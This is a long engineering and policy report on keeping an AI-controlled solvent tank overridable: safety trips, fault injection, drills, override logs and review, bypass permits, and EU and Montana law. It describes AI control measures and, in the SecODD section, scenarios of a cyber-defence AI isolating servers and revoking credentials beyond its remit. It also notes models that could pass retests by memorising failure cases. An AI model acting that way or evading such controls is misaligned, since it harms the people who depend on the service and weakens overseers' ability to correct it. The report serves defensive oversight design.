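| One sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 2 | 1 |
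| Two sensors, both must agree | 1 | 2 |
| Three sensors, any two can trip | 2 | 2 |

If the tank has two level sensors, either one should be able to trip the safety valve, because a hidden overflow can injure people and a forced trip usually only interrupts production. Adding a third sensor and requiring two of the three to trip the valve makes it harder for an attacker to force a trip and no easier to hide a high level. This holds only if the attacker has to reach each sensor separately. Three sensors that report through one network device are little better than one, because an attacker who controls the device can change all three readings.

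Physical plausibility checks work less well against an attacker than against a fault. A faulty gauge may jump by half a metre, but an attacker who knows that the level can rise by at most 0.3 m a minute will keep false readings below that rate. Ghanem makes the related point that security controls are easier to evade if they always trigger at the same threshold. Varying the threshold is reasonable for an intrusion monitor but would be a mistake for the 3.8 m trip, because that level is based on how long the valve takes to close.

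### Stopping the plant as an attack

Making a safe state easier to trigger also makes it easier for an attacker to stop the service, which may be all the attacker wants at a power station or a waterworks. The TRITON attackers apparently didn't intend the two shutdowns, but the refinery still lost 17 days. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue from the August shutdown at about $938,000, which seems low for a refinery.

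Asking for confirmation before every stop would make this attack harder but would also delay real emergency stops. A better design handles each request according to its source.

| Source of the request | Immediate response | Protection against abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Red button or the trip's own sensor | The safety valve shuts | Physical access only |
| Remote stop by a person | The safety valve shuts | Works once, until someone at the tank re-arms it |
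| Security alarm or doubtful reading | Inflow drops to 0.5 cubic metres a minute | A person or an independent sensor must confirm before the valve shuts |

The limit on the remote stop never delays the first command, and an attacker who forges a command can cause only one shutdown before the remote stop has to be re-armed. Before re-arming it, the person at the tank asks the remote operators whether they sent the command, and leaves the channel disconnected if nobody did. Until the remote stop is re-armed, a remote operator who sees a real leak has to telephone the site instead of using it, but the red buttons and the automatic trip still work.

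The milder response to a doubtful signal gives staff time to investigate. If the inlet shuts at 2.0 m, they have 9 minutes to decide whether the alarm is genuine before the orderly shutdown of the downstream process must begin. At an inflow of 0.5 cubic metres a minute, they have 24 minutes. The PID controller would be a worse choice because it relies on a gauge whose readings the attacker may have falsified. If the last trusted reading was 3.4 m, the inlet should still shut at once.

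A remote command can also affect many sites at once. An owner with 20 such tanks could let one remote account pause the AI at all of them, because each tank would continue on its PID controller. The same account should be able to shut the safety valve at only one tank at a time.

Automated cyber defences need similar restraint, since blocking suspicious network traffic can itself halt production. Ghanem describes a plant where an attacker steals an engineer's password. After an unusual login, the system requires stronger authentication from new remote users and records their sessions. When engineering software then starts on a workstation with no maintenance planned, the system adds decoy files and checks commands to the controllers more strictly. It proposes restricting those commands only if the evidence becomes stronger, and an operator must approve the restriction. If the activity is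 ordinary maintenance, the system loosens its controls again. Production continues during the early steps, so an attacker gains little by triggering them.

### When security delays an emergency action

Requiring a login helps keep strangers from using the controls, but it can also prevent an operator from acting in time. In the tank's worst case, an operator has 20 seconds after the 3.0 m alarm to turn the switch. If logging in with a password and a phone code takes 30 seconds, the level rises 0.15 m in that time, and the operator is too late even if they decide instantly.

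Treating stopping and starting differently mostly resolves the conflict between security and quick access. Anyone who can reach the red button may shut the safety valve without identifying themselves. Reopening it takes a key or a login, because a delay there does little harm. The panel switch that takes control of the inlet valve away from the AI should also work without a login, and a locked control room can keep strangers away from it. An intruder could still stop the plant, but requiring a password would endanger more people than it protected.

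IEC 62443, the main family of security standards for industrial control systems, also gives priority to the emergency action. Under part 3-3, a login requirement must not prevent a safety function from starting. Repeated wrong passwords also must not lock an account that someone needs for an essential function. Otherwise, an attacker could block the override by typing wrong passwords.

Automatic security responses can interfere with safety. BSI warns that a poorly considered response can push a control system outside the conditions it was designed for. Suppose a firewall isolates the tank's control network when it detects an intruder. The AI's heartbeat stops and the PID controller takes over, as planned. But if the PID controller receives its level reading through the same firewall, it loses the reading just as it takes over. This can happen if the security engineer doesn't know where the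 reading comes from, or if the safety engineer doesn't know that the firewall can isolate the network. BSI therefore wants both teams in the project from the start, commenting on each other's designs.

Software updates create a conflict that is harder to settle. Security requires frequent updates as people discover new weaknesses, but the evidence that a safety system works is valid only while the system stays the same. BSI doubts that leaving the safety system alone and updating only the protection around it can fully work. This approach nearly works on the tank, because the trip has no software. The PID controller does, so its owner must either leave a known weakness in place or update the controller and repeat the tests of the fallback. If the controller is well isolated, the update can usually wait for a planned shutdown, when staff have time to repeat the tests.

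## Testing the arrangements and reviewing each use

The solvent tank's command limits, monitors, fallback controller, manual override and safety trip are still only designs. Each relies on assumptions about the others, such as that the PID controller takes over within 15 seconds. Someone has to test these assumptions by deliberately causing faults before the AI controls the real valve.

### From simulation to the running plant

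The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends starting with quick, simplified tests on separate equipment, then moving to realistic test systems that include real hardware, and only then testing in production. A mistake in the first tests would do almost no harm, but one in production could spill solvent.

In simulation, the AI controls a computer model of the tank over thousands of runs, with the outflow stopping at different levels and inflows. Testers of conventional software concentrate on boundary values, such as a level of exactly 3.0 m, because they can predict what happens in between. Adelard warns that AI models can fail far from any obvious boundary, so the runs should cover ordinary levels as thoroughly as extreme ones.

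*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) sets out three options after testing: deploy the AI, reject it, or abstain and leave the plant to conventional control. Deploying a bad controller can cause an accident, whereas abstaining only forgoes the benefit the AI would have brought. An owner with weak evidence should therefore abstain and run more tests.

Good simulation results may not carry over to real equipment. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examined a learned controller for the heating network of a research factory. Over two days, its simulator matched the measured electricity to within 6 percent and the gas to within 5 percent. The controller ran stably on the real network but performed significantly worse than in simulation. A simulator can get two-day totals nearly right but still misjudge the timing of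 individual events, which the tank's protections depend on.

The second stage, *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, connects the real PID controller, selector, panel switch and network to a computer that simulates the tank. The computer sends a level signal and calculates the new level from the valve command that comes back. This stage can show whether the switch to the PID controller really takes 15 seconds. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes such a set-up for cars. The testers first record a "golden run" without faults, then repeat it with a fault and compare the two.

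During commissioning, engineers test the real tank. They can fill it with water first, so that an overflow isn't a fire hazard. But a float sits lower in most solvents than in water, so a float switch that trips at 3.8 m in water will trip at a slightly higher level in solvent. The engineers have to correct for this and time the valves again with solvent. The AI then only gives advice for a while before it gains control of the valve. Someone should deliberately take over from it in its first days of control, because a run without takeovers, like the one at Yokkaichi, leaves the override untested.

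Once the tank is in service, the tests continue on a schedule, because contacts corrode, staff change and people alter the network. The safety trip has its own test interval, taken from the risk calculation.

### Faults to inject

*Fault injection* means causing a fault on purpose to see whether the protections respond. A test needs a written pass condition before it starts, or the testers may accept whatever happens.

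| Fault | How to cause it on the tank | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen AI output | Halt the AI's calculation loop but leave its computer running | The heartbeat stops and the PID controller takes over |
| AI that fails to react | Hold its command at 1 cubic metre a minute and stop the outflow | The PID controller takes over at 3.4 m, after 14 minutes |
| Late command | Delay a command to increase the inflow until the level has passed 3.0 m | The limit software rejects it |
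| Lost network | Unplug the AI, then the network equipment that serves the whole tank | The PID controller takes over and still receives a level reading |
| Wrong sensor | Fix the gauge's signal at 2.0 m while the tank fills | The safety valve shuts at 3.8 m |
| Impossible reading | Send a blank, an absurdly high level and a reading dated tomorrow | The inflow goes to 0.5 cubic metres a minute |
| Jammed inlet valve | Disconnect the valve's motor while the valve is open | The red button and the trip each stop the inflow |

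Tests need to cover different kinds of fault. Saad Saoud, Doukhi and colleagues (2026), in *AgriSense*, tested the software that checks inputs to an AI in a simulated greenhouse. It rejected all 52 inputs that were missing, out of date or out of step with one another, but accepted all 64 with extreme or meaningless numbers and one with a future timestamp. With only the first set of tests, the check would have looked perfect. A separate guard on the robot's commands rejected all 90 faults in its own tests, but the two pieces of software do different jobs, so success in one is not evidence that the other works.

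The timing of the fault also matters. When Saad Saoud and colleagues injected faults while the robot was treating a plant and almost stationary, it reached a safe hold within half a second. In two tests where an obstacle blocked the robot while it was moving, it took more than three seconds to do so. On the tank, freezing the AI while the level is steady at 2.0 m is an easy test. A better test is to freeze it at 3.3 m with the inlet fully open, first on the simulated tank and then with water.

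Testers also have to confirm that the intended fault occurred. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) tried to delay a simulated robot's sensor readings by about 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. All three delays came out as 0.5 seconds, because the simulator had stored only half a second of readings by the time the robot requested one. Joy noticed and reported this. A tester who hadn't checked would have concluded that the robot could tolerate a delay of 1.5 seconds.

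A fault may leave no visible trace. In the car tests reported in *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis* (2026), losing data from the accelerator pedal sensor for less than three seconds had no distinguishable effect on the vehicle's speed. The controller may have handled the loss, or the fault may have been too short to matter. Testers can find out which by lengthening the fault until something changes, which also shows how much margin there is.

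Repeating the same fault tests with a conventional controller helps to find the cause of a failure. In Joy's tests of slipping grips, delays and unreachable targets, a robot succeeded in 33 of 60 runs with an LLM planner and in 33 of 60 with a fixed script, so the LLM did not cause the failures. *FaultGene* (2026) tests driving systems at a much lower level, flipping single bits in the processors so that the errors spread through later calculations. This is probably excessive for one tank, but reasonable for a computer that steers a car.

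### What to repeat after an update

Test results apply only to the version that engineers tested. Adelard notes that even changing the order of the training data can significantly alter a model, and expects any change to the data, the model or the training process to require complete revalidation. A change to an LLM's written instructions should require it too. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had an LLM choose purity targets for a simulated distillation column. The LLM drifted away from the required purity in 6 of 10 runs. It did so in none after a one-line change to its instructions, but a different one-line change could just as easily do harm.

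The tank's owner doesn't have to repeat everything after each change, because some parts have no connection to the AI.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained AI model | All simulated runs, the faults injected into real controllers, the review of unsafe commands, and a period of advice only |
| New limit software | Tests of every limit, with commands just inside and just outside it |
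| New inlet valve, gauge or PID controller | The handover tests, the switching boundary, and the AI's simulated runs with the new equipment |
| New network equipment or firewall | The lost-network and isolation tests |

Earlier tests of the red button remain valid after the AI model is replaced, because the new model doesn't affect the wire from the button to the safety valve. Replacing the valve does affect the AI, which was trained and tested for the old one.

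Eide and Holt would add every confirmed failure to the set of tests that a later version must pass. This is sensible, but if developers train the next model on those same cases, it could pass by learning them individually. Testers should therefore vary the details of each case. If the AI once failed when the outflow stopped at 2.4 m, they should also test stops at 2.1 and 2.7 m.

An owner can retest after a change only if someone knows about it. Rosenthal points out that suppliers of commercial LLMs may update them without telling users. For equipment that can injure people, the contract should therefore keep the model version fixed, or the owner should run the model on site.

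### What drills can prove

Fault injection tests the equipment. A drill also tests whether people use it correctly and in time. If an override fails on a fraction *p* of occasions, the chance that *n* independent drills all succeed is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If an override fails 10 percent of the time, the chance that it works in 29 straight drills is 0.9^29, or about 4.7 percent. Because that is below 5 percent, anyone who sees it work in all 29 drills can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than 10 percent of the time.

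| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Drills needed without a failure | Drills needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 10% of the time | 29 | 46 |
| Fails less than 5% of the time | 59 | 93 |
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 299 | 473 |

If each of five crews drills every two months, the owner reaches 29 drills in about a year and 299 in about ten. Drills can therefore support a modest claim about people's reliability, but not an ambitious one. They also provide more evidence about the site than about any one crew, since a crew that succeeds in all six of its drills in a year could still have a failure rate of nearly 40 percent.

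The arithmetic works only if the drills resemble real events and don't all share the same favourable conditions. Pressing the red button 29 times in one afternoon shows little more than pressing it once, because the faults that matter, such as corrosion, develop over months. Twenty-nine drills with a slow rise in level don't test what happens when a gauge sticks. An owner who dismisses a failed drill as a fluke and carries on counting will reach 29 without having shown that the override is reliable. If the crew failed because a label was confusing, the owner should replace the label and start the count again.

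Operators know that an *announced* drill is coming. Such a drill is a good way to check that the switch works, that people know the procedure and that the valve closes in time, but it can't show whether the operators would have noticed the problem. The timed drills at three chemical companies had the same weakness.

An *unannounced* drill can also test whether operators notice a problem. On the tank, the drill leader could secretly hold the inflow at 1.3 cubic metres a minute while the outflow runs normally. The level rises by 0.03 m a minute, and the alarm sounds at 3.0 m after about 33 minutes. The operator then has 13 minutes 20 seconds to take the valve to manual and shut it before the PID controller steps in. The fallback and the safety trip stay active, so the tank won't spill even if nobody reacts. The leader records whether anyone reacted before the alarm and, if not, how long they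 took to react after it.

During a surprise drill, an operator may shut down the downstream process unnecessarily, and a crew that has had several such drills may mistake a real emergency for another one. The leader therefore needs a phrase that ends the drill at once and should never ask operators to ignore an alarm. Crews also talk to each other, so the second crew to face the same drill may expect it. Frequent announced drills with a few varied surprises are probably the best mix, as long as the owner counts the two kinds separately. If crews succeed in 25 announced drills and 4 unannounced ones, only the 4 count as tests of whether operators notice a problem.

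### The record of an event

If the AI raises the inflow just as the outflow stops, and an operator takes over four minutes later, the log must contain at least eight items for reviewers to reconstruct what happened.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 14:02:00, level 2.00 m, inflow 1.0 cubic metre a minute |
| Model version | Identifier of the AI model and of the limit software |
| Proposal | Raise the inflow to 1.25 |
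| Checks | Level below 3.0 m, step no more than 0.25, a minute since the last step: all passed |
| Approval | Not required |
| Command | Sent at 14:02:01; valve in position at 14:02:06 |
| Override | 14:06:00, control-room panel, manual, "close" |
| Result | Inlet shut at 14:06:25; level peaks at 2.53 m |

The last three items should rely on the selector and the valve's position sensor, as the operator's display does. The log should also include what was on the operator's screen, since a wrong display can lead a sensible person to make wrong decisions.

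Refused proposals belong in the log too. Rosenthal's safety check simulates each of the LLM's proposals 30 minutes ahead. If it blocks one, it records the rejected proposal, the rule it would have broken, the margin on all nine rules and the replacement target. Because the check contains no AI, an investigator can run it again on the same data and get the same decision. The margins are especially useful because a proposal that passed narrowly may be the first sign of trouble.

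The model version can be hard to record accurately. Rosenthal switched off one LLM's step-by-step reasoning, but the company hosting the model ran it with reasoning anyway. A log of only the requested settings would have been wrong, so the log needs the settings actually in force, as far as the owner can establish them.

Eide and Holt want logs that reveal tampering and take their timestamps from a trusted outside clock. One way to reveal tampering is to store with each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the one before, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain of codes. The shared clock is just as important for the tank. If the AI's computer ran five minutes slow, the log would appear to show the AI raising the inflow at 13:57, long before the outflow stopped. Storage is a smaller problem. Eide and Holt calculate that one reading a second for five years comes to about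 150 million entries.

### Reviewing an override

The review starts with who was right, the AI or the operator, and in the example both were. Raising the inflow was reasonable if the outflow was running, and the AI had no outflow reading to check. The operator noticed the level rising five times as fast as it should have and was right to intervene. Blaming the AI would lead the owner to retrain it, which wouldn't help because the AI would still need a flow meter on the outlet.

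A simulation can show what would have happened without the override. Here the level would have reached 3.4 m at about 14:13, and the PID controller would have taken over. Nothing would have spilled, but that doesn't make the override a mistake. Adelard wants operators to challenge an AI when something seems wrong, even if the investigation later finds no fault. If operators face an awkward interview after every unnecessary override, they will start to hesitate, like those at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask for permission.

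Reviewing only the overrides would miss the times when somebody should have intervened and didn't, so the reviewers should also search the log for takeovers by the PID controller, trips, and long runs of refused proposals. Some refusals are not the AI's fault. In one set of Rosenthal's tests, 534 of 590 interventions occurred because the required purity lay exactly on a safety limit, so even sensible proposals broke the rule. Reviewers who counted these as AI errors would have tried to correct the AI instead of the conflict between the purity requirement and the limit.

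The next question is whether anyone can undo the action. The extra 5.3 cubic metres in the tank will drain in a little over five minutes once the outflow restarts with the inlet shut, but a spill is irreversible. If a new model caused the problem, the owner can go back to the previous one, provided engineers have kept it with its test results and nobody has changed the valve or gauge since, which would leave the old model untested on the current equipment.

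Finally, someone has to decide whether the AI gets its authority back. Eide and Holt propose that automatic rules be able to reduce the AI's authority but that only people be able to increase it, which suits the tank well. In the heating network that Lademann and colleagues describe, by contrast, a rule-based controller takes over when the storage temperature leaves the permitted range and returns control as soon as the temperature is back inside. This is convenient, but it lets the same fault recur without anyone investigating it.

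On the tank, any operator may take control away from the AI. After a lost network link, the operator on duty may restore AI control once the technical conditions for the handover are met. After a takeover at 3.4 m, restoring AI control should require two signatures, one from operations and one from a safety engineer who didn't build the AI. The rules should name both people by role. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published safety frameworks of AI companies name someone who can expand a model's use but no one who can reduce it.

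Eide and Holt set out a route back for an AI that has lost its authority. At first it acts only when a person confirms each consequential step, and then it works for a set period under full supervision. An audit must establish the cause and confirm the repair before the AI regains its former authority, and an AI whose authorisation was revoked must pass its whole certification again. Eide and Holt want this route defined in advance because operators who believe a suspension is permanent have an incentive to hide problems.

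### Temporary bypasses

Maintenance sometimes requires staff to disable a protection, and they may not leave it in its working position afterwards, as happened with the switches at Buncefield and Petro Rabigh.

Without the trip, the tank would overflow about 0.05 times a year. The tolerated rate is 0.0001 times a year, so bypassing the trip for 17.5 hours uses up a whole year's allowance. If staff can't shut off the solvent supply during the bypass, the AI should at least hand over control to the PID controller.

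Each bypass needs a permit that states what it disables, why, who approved it, what protects the tank in the meantime and when it expires. An alarm should repeat until the bypass ends, and the outgoing crew should read the list of open bypasses to the incoming crew. A short test, such as raising the float and watching the safety valve shut, is much better evidence that the protection is back than a signature. Nobody should be able to bypass the trip and the fallback at the same time, and the AI should be unable to bypass either.

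Relaxed limits are also bypasses, though people rarely treat them that way. For example, a manager might raise the AI's inflow cap from 1.5 to 2 cubic metres a minute for a busy week and not lower it afterwards, and someone might later have it raised to 2.5. Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI coding agents, where reviewers check each change separately and nobody examines the cumulative effect. Comparing all current settings with the approved ones each month would catch this.

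### SecODD and automated cyber defence

Kang and colleagues apply many of the same ideas to AI that defends computer networks, where a wrong action can cut off a hospital's or factory's systems within seconds. Their framework, SecODD, gives the AI four control states.

| State | What the AI may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose actions for a person to approve | A response plan that awaits an analyst's approval |
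| Reversible automated | Act alone if it can undo the action within a set time | Quarantining one computer for a few minutes |
| High-impact automated | Take serious actions with prior authorisation and a compulsory review afterwards | Freezing an account that a critical service uses |
| Halt | Almost nothing, because its authority shrinks to a minimum | The AI after an emergency stop |

SecODD includes two time measures, override latency and recovery completion time. In the example audits, 95 percent of overrides must fall within a set latency limit. Recovery completion time runs from the start of a rollback until the system is back in a safe state. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the AI is no longer allowed to act alone until a new test succeeds.

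An owner needs 59 drills without a late override to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of overrides miss the latency target. Even then, up to one override in 20 could be late, which is too many for an action that can't be undone.

An operator must also be able to halt the AI through at least two independent channels. Kang and colleagues don't specify which, but a command on the security console and a way to physically disconnect the AI's server would be a reasonable pair. Two buttons that need the same login server would not be independent.

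In the first of two scenarios, the AI detects files being renamed in bulk on an important server, classifies this as ransomware and isolates the machine. Staff are in fact carrying out an approved data migration, and isolating the server cuts customers off from a service. The AI passes the checks on records, override latency and rollback but fails the check on scope, because nobody had included the migration in its operating conditions. The remedies are to limit the AI to advising when it has no information about planned changes, and to require two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything.

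In the second scenario, clocks drift during maintenance, so people's one-time login codes stop working. The AI wrongly classifies the failed logins as an attack and revokes credentials throughout the organisation. The response fails on scope, and it fails on human oversight because the matter reaches a person only afterwards. Kang and colleagues would remove this power from the AI and require two people to approve any such step. The second halt channel also has to be truly separate, because the person trying to stop the AI might be among those locked out.

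Kang and colleagues invented the facts in these scenarios, applied their own rules to them and recorded which criteria passed. They didn't test an AI or time any operators, so the results can't show that SecODD would prevent an outage in a working security centre.

The first scenario also shows a weakness in the scoring. The AI passes three of the four criteria even though customers have lost their service, because a fast override limits the length of an outage but does not prevent it. The criterion for records should also be stricter. A log can pass with 95 percent of the required items, but if the model version is missing, investigators may never find out which AI made the mistake.

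## Checking the design against law and official guidance

The owner of the solvent tank now has test results, drill records and a log of every override. The law may require some of these, while others only follow official advice. As of December 2026, few laws deal specifically with taking control of a plant away from an AI. Two European laws and one from Montana create duties, although most of the European duties don't apply yet. Nine government agencies have also published non-binding advice. Older laws on workplace safety and major hazards apply to the tank whether or not an AI controls it.

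### The stop requirement in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider is whoever develops the system and supplies it, or puts it into service under their own name, so a plant that trains its own AI can be a provider. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, allow for automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

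The Act doesn't define "safe state" or set a time limit for reaching it. It also requires the AI system to halt, not the equipment it controls. A button that stops the tank's AI and leaves the inlet half open might satisfy the wording, but if the outflow had stopped, the tank would overflow 13 minutes 20 seconds after leaving its normal level. A designer should therefore apply the requirement to the tank as well as the software, which the panel switch and the red button do together.

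### Which control systems count as high-risk

A control system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on that list. The second is if the AI is a safety component of a product regulated under EU law, such as a lift or pressure equipment, and an outside body must assess that product.

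The solvent tank's AI is therefore probably not high-risk, although its supplier should check the rules on equipment for explosive atmospheres. If the same AI controlled the inlet of a drinking-water reservoir, whether it was high-risk would depend on whether it was a safety component.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely to optimise performance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

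An owner might argue that the reservoir's AI only saves energy and that a separate trip prevents any harm. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether to judge the AI's failure with or without such protections. However, the risk calculation for the solvent tank starts from 0.5 dangerous commands a year, and an owner with a similar calculation for the reservoir could hardly tell a regulator that the AI's failures endanger nobody. The owner has a better argument in the original Act's introductory recitals, which describe safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. An AI that runs the inlet doesn't fit that description well. Until regulators or courts settle the point, it is safer to assume that Article 14 applies.

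### The new dates

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed uses, including critical infrastructure (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |
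| 2 August 2030 | AI Act duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A system already in service on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model if their design is unchanged. A supplier could therefore keep selling a controller without the Article 14 features for years. A waterworks run by a public authority must comply by August 2030 at the latest.

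The Omnibus does not settle whether retraining is a significant change in design. A lawyer could argue that the design is the same because only the model's internal numbers have changed. A safety engineer would repeat most of the tests after retraining, which is a good time for the owner to recheck the legal position.

### Machinery

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, but hardly at all to those in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, where separate laws for each industry have to include similar requirements. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Article 14 won't apply directly to an AI that is high-risk only because it is a safety component of a machine.

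Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) describes the machinery exclusion as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. Supporters argued that applying both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation would duplicate rules and hinder innovation. The rules did overlap, but some of the protections needed under the exclusion have not yet been written. The European Commission has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 14, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Summaries of the law can be confusing on this point. For example, the law firm Cooley explains the change correctly but still includes machinery in its table of AI Act deadlines.

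The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006 and already contains several relevant requirements:

- A fault in the control system, or a reasonably foreseeable attack on it, must not create a hazardous situation.
- Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command.
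- Most machines need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode.
- A control system with "self-evolving" behaviour must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- If a self-evolving component uses machine learning to perform a safety function, an outside body has to assess it.

The Regulation also requires software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines to be able to record data on their safety-related decisions. This data must remain available for a year, and records of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

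The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that stops learning before installation. The cautious reading is that it does, because a frozen model can still behave in ways that nobody specified.

These duties fall mainly on the manufacturer. But an owner who substantially modifies a machine can legally become its manufacturer. Adding an AI can have this effect if the original maker didn't foresee it and it creates a hazard that requires new protective measures. A storage tank isn't a machine in itself, but a supplier who sells the pump, motorised valve and controls as one working unit may well be selling machinery. The tank's owner should settle whether the unit counts as machinery before signing the contract.

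### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana came close to requiring an override for AI in critical infrastructure. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), introduced in January by Republican senator Daniel Zolnikov, was mainly meant to limit government restrictions on owning and using computers, but it also contained three duties for anyone using an AI to control critical infrastructure. They would have had to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time", and to consider the disruption a full shutdown might cause before carrying one out. They would also have needed a fallback plan that could keep the facility running without the AI, which they would have had to review and test every year.

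A Senate committee removed all three duties on 25 February. According to LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025), the amended bill passed the Senate 50 to 0 and the House 61 to 38, and the governor signed it on 16 April. LegiScan's summary still describes the bill as requiring shutdowns, which could mislead someone who doesn't read the final text.

The enacted version, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as that of the American standards agency NIST. The user develops the policy after deploying the AI, and the act sets no deadline. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply. The act doesn't mention an override, a test or a penalty. It applies only to an AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee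 Computational Freedom* (2025) points out that the act never defines "consequential decision".

The amendment also changed the act's examples of a compelling interest, which a government body must show to restrict the use of computers. The original bill listed the ability to shut down an AI and restore human control. The final version lists having a risk management policy instead. The list isn't exhaustive, so a Montana city could still try to require an override at its waterworks, but its case would be harder to make.

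No other state appears to have passed the stronger clause. The Ohio General Assembly's *Am. H. B. No. 392*, in the version a House committee approved, would require a risk management policy but no override. New Hampshire's version did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from a conservative group that drafts laws for state legislators, omits even the policy requirement.

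California has considered a different approach in a bill that would require a person to approve nearly every action an AI proposed in infrastructure run by state agencies, according to a California Assembly analysis. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the Assembly held up a bill on AI in critical infrastructure in 2025, and that its sponsor returned in February 2026 with one that would require human oversight of AI in electricity and gas networks. Even with an approval requirement, an operator still needs an override to stop an action already under way.

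Montana's original clause would have been slightly better than a policy alone, but its annual test would have shown little about how reliably people perform. Even a modest claim about their reliability needs 29 successful drills, which would take 29 years at one drill a year. The clause also required a return to human control, which in the tank's worst case is slower and more dangerous than switching to the PID controller.

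### Advice from nine agencies

The most practical official text is the set of principles for AI in operational technology published in December 2025 by the American agency CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies. The agencies state that following the principles is voluntary, but an owner can make parts of them binding by writing them into a supplier's contract. The agencies suggest specifying when AI features can be switched off and giving the operator control over this.

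The official guidance recommends failsafes that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. This is better than Montana's original wording because it lets the designer choose whichever is safer. It also recommends that owners set thresholds for leaving AI control, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety limits. Emergency plans should cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

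The agencies advise limiting AI's active control when no person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. This is good advice for slow processes, but in the tank's worst case a person in the loop would also react too late.

The document's firmest statement is its warning against using language models for safety decisions, on the grounds that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. The tank complies easily, since a float switch triggers the safety valve and no language model can send commands to either valve.

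### What the tank's owner could show

Most of the evidence already exists because the designer needed it for safety. The owner mainly has to match it to each requirement and replace vague terms with numbers. The table includes Montana's deleted clause because another legislature could revive it.

| Requirement | Evidence from the tank | What the owner has to define |
|---|---|---|
| Halt in a safe state (AI Act) | Tests of the panel switch and red button, and the table of first actions and time limits | The safe state: inlet shut for up to 15 minutes from the normal level, then an orderly shutdown downstream |
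| Ability to correct the machine at all times (Machinery Regulation) | Override tests with the AI's computer frozen and the network unplugged | Which failures "at all times" includes, such as a power cut |
| Return to human control in a reasonable time (deleted from Montana's bill) | Timed drills, announced and unannounced | A time limit for each fault |
| Reasonable risk management policy (Montana) | The list of unsafe commands, the risk calculation and the rules on who may restore AI control | How much risk is acceptable: one overflow in 10,000 years |
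| Thresholds for leaving AI control (joint guidance) | The calculation behind the 3.4 m switching level, and its test with the real valve | Which readings and faults trigger the switch |
| Limited active control (joint guidance) | The inflow cap, the log of refused commands and the approvals for larger inflows | Which commands need a person's approval |

"Reasonable" is the hardest of these terms to replace with a number, because the right number depends on the fault. After the 3.0 m alarm, the tank's operator has more than 13 minutes in the slow drift but only 20 seconds in the worst case. A court used to the common ten-minute rule might consider five minutes a reasonable time to return to human control, but if the inlet were fully open and the outflow stopped, the tank would by then have been overflowing for 1 minute 40 seconds.

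The owner should therefore calculate a limit for each fault and record it before the AI starts work. If no person can meet the limit, the record should name the automatic protection that acts instead and include its test results. This would give an inspector something specific to check and be more convincing than a definition of "reasonable" written after an accident.
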